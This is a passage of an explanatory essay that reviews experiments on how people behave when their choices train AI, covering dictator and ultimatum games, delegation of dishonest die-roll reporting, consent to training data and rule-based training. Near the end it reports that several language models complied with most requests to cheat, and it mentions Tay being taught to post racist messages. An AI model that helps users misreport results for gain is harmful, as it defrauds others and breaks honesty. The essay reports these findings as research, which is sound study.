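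In one 2021 abstract, Klockmann and colleagues write that people chose "more egalitarian payoff allocations" when their data affected only others, as in Full Pivotality-Others. Judging by the December 2021 figures, this is true compared with Shared Pivotality and No Pivotality, but not compared with the baseline.

### What the researchers did not measure

Klockmann and colleagues varied how much influence dictators had but did not ask them how responsible they felt. The final questionnaire covered personal details, familiarity with AI, confidence in it and understanding of the algorithm. Dictators also rated how satisfied they were with the algorithm's decision and how well it matched their preferences. The researchers inferred the feeling of responsibility from the dictators' choices, whereas Falk and Szech asked participants how pivotal they thought they were and could relate the answers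 to behaviour.

Other explanations are therefore possible. Someone who trains an algorithm alone might feel more closely watched, since its decisions will reflect only their character. Dictators might also have expected an algorithm with 100 sources to make fewer mistakes. Klockmann and colleagues acknowledge that they did not ask dictators about this beforehand, but their later ratings of the algorithm did not differ significantly between treatments.

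It is also unclear whether shared training makes people more selfish than usual or sole control makes them more generous than usual. Dictators remained fully responsible for the direct payment in every treatment, so sharing responsibility for the algorithm should not have excused harm done through that payment. Perhaps training an algorithm alone adds a reason to be generous, and sharing the task removes it. Klockmann and colleagues note that positive values of both alpha and beta, as in the two treatments with a sole trainer, are unusual in such experiments. This is consistent with extra generosity, but confirming it would require a comparison group that made the same choices without training an algorithm.

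### Beliefs about other dictators

After their 30 choices, dictators in every treatment except Full Pivotality predicted what an algorithm trained only on the other contributors' data would do. They earned 100 points for each correct prediction. The analysis uses three of the games, so a dictator could predict between zero and three selfish decisions. Klockmann and colleagues describe this part as exploratory.

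Dictators who expected others to be more selfish were more selfish themselves. Each additional X choice they expected was associated with an 8.8-point higher share of X in their own choices. The figure was 13.5 points in Full Pivotality-Others, 7.6 in Shared Pivotality and 5.3 in No Pivotality, where it was not significant. Klockmann and colleagues suggest that people with real influence over others' pay use others' selfishness to justify their own, a justification that people without such influence do not need.

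The data do not show this convincingly. An effect can be significant in one group and not in another even when the two groups barely differ. Here the gap between 13.5 and 5.3 points is 8.2 points, with a standard error of about 4.9, so the gap could easily be due to chance (p ≈ 0.09).

Klockmann and colleagues also calculate that, in Full Pivotality-Others, a dictator who expected three selfish decisions would choose X over 80% more often than one who expected none. But none of the 30 dictators in that treatment expected three, and only two expected none. The dictators' own choices may also have shaped their expectations, since people who had just made 30 selfish choices could have assumed that others were like them.

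## Whether the findings carry over to other experiments and to AI training today

The two experiments cannot show whether people become more generous or more selfish when they know that an algorithm will learn from their choices, because every dictator knew this. Klockmann and colleagues say in the pivotality paper that they did not set out to study this question. Other researchers have since used a different game to compare people who train an AI with people who do not.

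### Groups with and without training

In *Humans Forgo Reward to Instill Fairness into AI* (2023), Treiman, Ho and Kool of Washington University in St. Louis report two experiments with the ultimatum game. A proposer offers a way to split $10, and a responder accepts or rejects it. If the responder rejects it, neither gets anything. A responder who cared only about money would accept every offer, but people often reject very low ones.

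All participants were responders, and each answered 24 offers of $1 to $6, half from an AI and half from other people. In the first experiment, the researchers told 110 participants that their answers would train an AI, which they would face in a later session. These participants saw a picture of a webcam in every round as a reminder. The other 103 participants heard nothing about training and did not see the picture.

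The training group rejected more offers of $1 to $3 than the control group (p = 0.01), while the groups hardly differed on offers of $4 to $6 (p = 0.58). The test statistic for the low offers implies a modest gap of about 0.36 standard deviations.

These participants may have been acting out of self-interest. The researchers paid out 5% of the earnings from one randomly drawn round, so rejecting a $2 offer cost 10 cents at most. The later session paid 15%, so participants would earn 45 cents more in the drawn round if the AI had learned to offer $5 instead of $2.

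The second experiment added a group whose answers would train an AI that only other people would face. Both training groups rejected more low offers than the control group (p < 0.001), by roughly 0.6 to 0.7 standard deviations. Rejections did not differ detectably between those who trained the AI for themselves and those who trained it for others (p = 0.69).

Similarly, sole trainers in the pivotality experiment chose X about as often whether the algorithm decided for their own pair or for another. The control group also shows that training an algorithm can change behaviour, which makes it more plausible that those sole trainers were unusually generous because of it.

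But rejecting a low offer leaves both players with nothing and defends the responder's claim to a fair share, whereas a dictator who chooses Y hands over their own money. Treiman and colleagues say it is unclear whether their result extends to the dictator game. The stakes were also lower in their experiment. Rejecting a $3 offer carried a 1 in 24 chance of losing 15 cents, which is less than a cent on average. Giving up 220 points in the dictator game cost about 7 euro cents on average, before counting any effect on the algorithm's decision.

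The studies also differed in whom the AI would later affect. In the ultimatum experiments, these people were all responders, who would all benefit from a fairer AI proposer. In the Externality treatment, a generous algorithm would help the later receiver at the later dictator's expense. This may be one reason why the prospect of affecting others mattered in the ultimatum experiments but had no visible effect in the Externality treatment.

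The webcam picture may have made people feel watched, which complicates the comparison with the control group. Participants also had to guess how the AI would use their answers. They would have had a good reason to punish low offers if they imagined an AI that maximised its own earnings, but not if they imagined one that copied human responders.

In a later study, *Do People Think Fast or Slow When Training AI?* (2025), Treiman, Ho and Kool instead had participants train an AI to respond to proposals that the participants or other people would make in a follow-up session. Participants who would later make proposals to this AI could earn more by teaching it to accept low offers, and accepting those offers also paid more immediately. Participants still rejected unfair offers. The researchers conclude that people relied on intuition rather than deliberation. However, someone who thought carefully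 and valued fairness more than a few cents would also have rejected those offers, so the choices alone do not show whether people deliberated.

The change in behaviour can also outlast the training. Treiman, Ho and Kool (2024), in *The consequences of AI training on human decision-making*, report five experiments in which people adjusted their answers to make an AI's proposals fairer. The researchers then invited participants to play again and told them their answers would no longer train an AI. Those who had previously trained an AI kept behaving differently. The researchers interpret this as a habit, although a wish to seem consistent could have the same effect. A dictator-game experiment on the effect of training would therefore need separate groups, because people who had already trained an algorithm might not return to their usual choices.

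### Whether people read what they agree to

Participants in these studies could hardly miss that they were training an AI. Outside the laboratory, people may learn this only from a consent form. In *Opting In?* (2026), Treiman, Ho and Kool let some participants choose whether to contribute to AI training and whether to read how their data would train an AI for future participants. Most agreed to contribute, and most did not read the information.

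Participants who read the information rejected unfair offers more often, while those who agreed without reading it behaved much like people who knew nothing about the training. Participants chose whether to read, so the readers may have cared more about fairness from the start. In a second experiment, participants spent about as long reading longer explanations as short ones, and changed their behaviour about as much.

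The dictators in the experiments by Klockmann and colleagues had to pass control questions before they could start, so they resembled the minority who read the information. If most people click through without reading it, their choices may be much closer to ordinary behaviour than the experiments suggest.

People who do pay attention won't necessarily teach an AI good behavior. In 2016, Microsoft released Tay, a Twitter chatbot designed to learn from its conversations. Users deliberately taught it to post racist and sexist messages, and Microsoft shut it down within 16 hours.

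### Choosing data for one's own agent

A person can also train an AI by choosing examples that other people have produced. *Delegation to artificial intelligence can increase dishonest behaviour* (Köbis, Rahwan and colleagues, 2025) describes a study of this kind, which involved the Center for Humans and Machines, where Klockmann and von Schenk had worked. In it, 597 people in the United States reported ten die rolls or had a machine report them. Each report paid one cent per point, so reporting a six after rolling a two earned four extra cents.

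| How the participant produced the reports | Participants | Share who were fully honest |
|---|---|---|
| Reported each roll personally | 152 | 95% |
| Wrote a rule for each possible roll | 142 | About 75% |
| Chose one of three datasets to train the machine | 150 | About 50% |
| Set a dial between "maximize accuracy" and "maximize profit" | 153 | About 15% |

In the dataset condition, one dataset contained only honest reports, another contained only sixes, and the third contained some inflated reports. Each showed ten rolls but only five reports, to leave some uncertainty about what the machine would do. In a second experiment, 801 people could choose whether to delegate. About half did, and their honesty in each condition was very similar.

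Participants in the delegation study had complete control over their machine's training, yet they cheated far more than people who reported the rolls themselves. This seems to contradict the pivotality experiment, but the two studies differed in how people supplied the data. Dictators in the pivotality experiment trained the algorithm through 30 choices of their own, any of which could take real money from the receiver. Participants in the delegation study picked a ready-made dataset and never had to enter a false number. Control over an algorithm may therefore encourage restraint only when people also have to perform the acts it learns from.

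Köbis and colleagues attribute the result to deniability. Choosing a dataset or a goal lets people profit from cheating without spelling it out. Deniability cannot be the whole explanation, because honesty also fell by about 20 percentage points when participants had to write the dishonest rule explicitly. Leaving the reporting to a machine may by itself have made cheating easier.

Two of the three datasets participants could choose from involved cheating. This could exaggerate the differences, because a careless participant who picked one at random would probably count as a cheat. The main findings still held when the researchers analysed the reported numbers instead of the three categories.

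### From 30 choices to a language model

The random forest in the dictator games learned directly from the kind of decision it would later make. Language models learn less directly. Developers first train a model to predict the next piece of text in a huge collection written by many people, then adjust its behaviour, partly with ratings from paid workers who compare its answers.

A selfish choice in the dictator game pushes the algorithm toward selfish choices. A selfish remark online affects a language model less directly, because it is only one example of how people write, and the training text also contains criticism of selfishness. Later training strongly affects which of these the finished model follows.

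| Feature | No Pivotality treatment | Authors of online text | Paid raters |
|---|---|---|---|
| One person's share of the data | 1% | Far below 1% | Small, but larger than a typical author's |
| Knows that the data train an AI | Yes | Often not | Yes |
| Receives instructions on what to prefer | No | No | Usually |
| Earns more when the data are selfish | Yes | Rarely | No |

The experiments most closely resemble AI training today in the small share of the data that each person supplies. Someone with a million words in a collection of ten trillion would supply one ten-millionth of it, which is 100,000 times smaller than the 1% share in No Pivotality. The smaller share need not make people any more selfish, because reducing it from 50% to 1% in the experiment had little effect.

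Many authors, however, do not know that they are contributing to a dataset, so they cannot excuse their choices by pointing to their small share of it. In the interviews for *Secondary Stakeholders in AI* (2025), participants described many contributors as uninformed and said that these contributors would refuse if they knew. One interviewee realised that all of her public research blogs had become training data without her having any say.

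Klockmann and colleagues acknowledge that people are not always aware of how companies use their data, but expect that people will more often know when they are training an AI system. They cite the European Union's proposed AI regulation of 2021 in support. The passage they quote would require providers to tell people that they are interacting with an AI system, but not that their behaviour trains one, so it only weakly supports their expectation.

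People who do find out that their data trains AI can respond in ways that the dictator games did not allow. In *AI and the Dynamic Supply of Training Data*, Peukert, Abeillon and colleagues (2024) study contributors to the photography site Unsplash whose works became training data for commercial AI, and point out that creators can restrict access to existing works, make different ones or stop creating. A dictator had to make 30 choices and could decide only what to choose.

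Refusing does not always work, either. In *How Do Data Owners Say No?*, Lee, Hong and colleagues (2026) examined CommonPool, a large collection of images and captions from the web. They estimate that 9% to 13% of its samples contain watermarks, and conclude that current data collection methods do not fully respect the ways owners express their wishes.

Paid raters are more like the dictators because they know what their work is for. But they judge a model's answers, and their pay does not normally rise when they favour a selfish one. A rater who would keep 980 points in the dictator game loses no money by preferring an answer that recommends sharing. Raters who feel that their judgments hardly matter may be more likely to skim the answers than to favour selfish ones, but the dictator games did not test this.

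The findings apply more directly to software that learns from choices in which people have something to gain. Klockmann and colleagues mention financial advice, where a recommendation affects how the provider and the investor share the profits. An assistant that learned only from one user's past decisions would be closer to Full Pivotality, which they describe as a "what if" scenario.

### Informing people or writing rules

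One possible remedy is to make people feel more responsible for the data they produce. Merely telling dictators about later participants had no detectable effect in the Externality treatment. The ultimatum experiments had more encouraging results, but they reminded participants in every round. Developers who want people to take their contribution seriously probably need to tell them about it at the moment of choice, since few will read a long explanation beforehand.

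In both papers, Klockmann and colleagues recommend giving machines explicit ethical rules instead of simply combining what people do. The case for this does not depend on a large effect of pivotality, because even in the baseline treatment, dictators chose X in about two-thirds of the conflict games. An algorithm that copied them would often be selfish.

Some developers now use written rules in training. Anthropic and OpenAI publish principles for their language models, and in Anthropic's "constitutional AI" method, a model criticises and revises its own answers using such principles. These rules add to imitation but do not replace it, because the model still learns what words like "fair" mean from human writing.

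General principles may also be too weak to stop a specific kind of harm. In another part of their study, Köbis and colleagues gave four language models requests for full cheating. Without extra warnings, Llama 3.3 complied with 79% of them and GPT-4, GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet with 98%. GPT-4 refused most of the time when reminded that dishonesty violates fairness and integrity. The other three still usually complied unless the user's request ended with an explicit ban on misreporting die rolls. The experiment shows that a model can receive a sound general rule and fail to apply it, but these models are now old, and the experiment tested instructions given during use rather than principles used in training.

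Someone also has to choose the rules, and reasonable rules can conflict. In the game with (980, 170) for X and (760, 490) for Y, choosing Y both raises the total and narrows the gap. In the game with (440, 710) for X and (220, 1030) for Y, maximising the total means choosing Y, while reducing inequality means choosing X. Treiman and colleagues give the example of allocating donated kidneys, where people disagree about how much weight to give waiting time, age and urgency.

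If a company writes the rules, a few employees decide for everyone the software affects. Klockmann and colleagues ask how democracies could involve citizens instead, without weakening their sense of responsibility. In a large vote, each citizen would again have almost no influence. That would matter less behind a veil of ignorance, where voters don't know their future position in society. But Klockmann and colleagues think explicit rules are needed most in societies with little social mobility, where people can predict their future position. Voters there would know which rules favour them.
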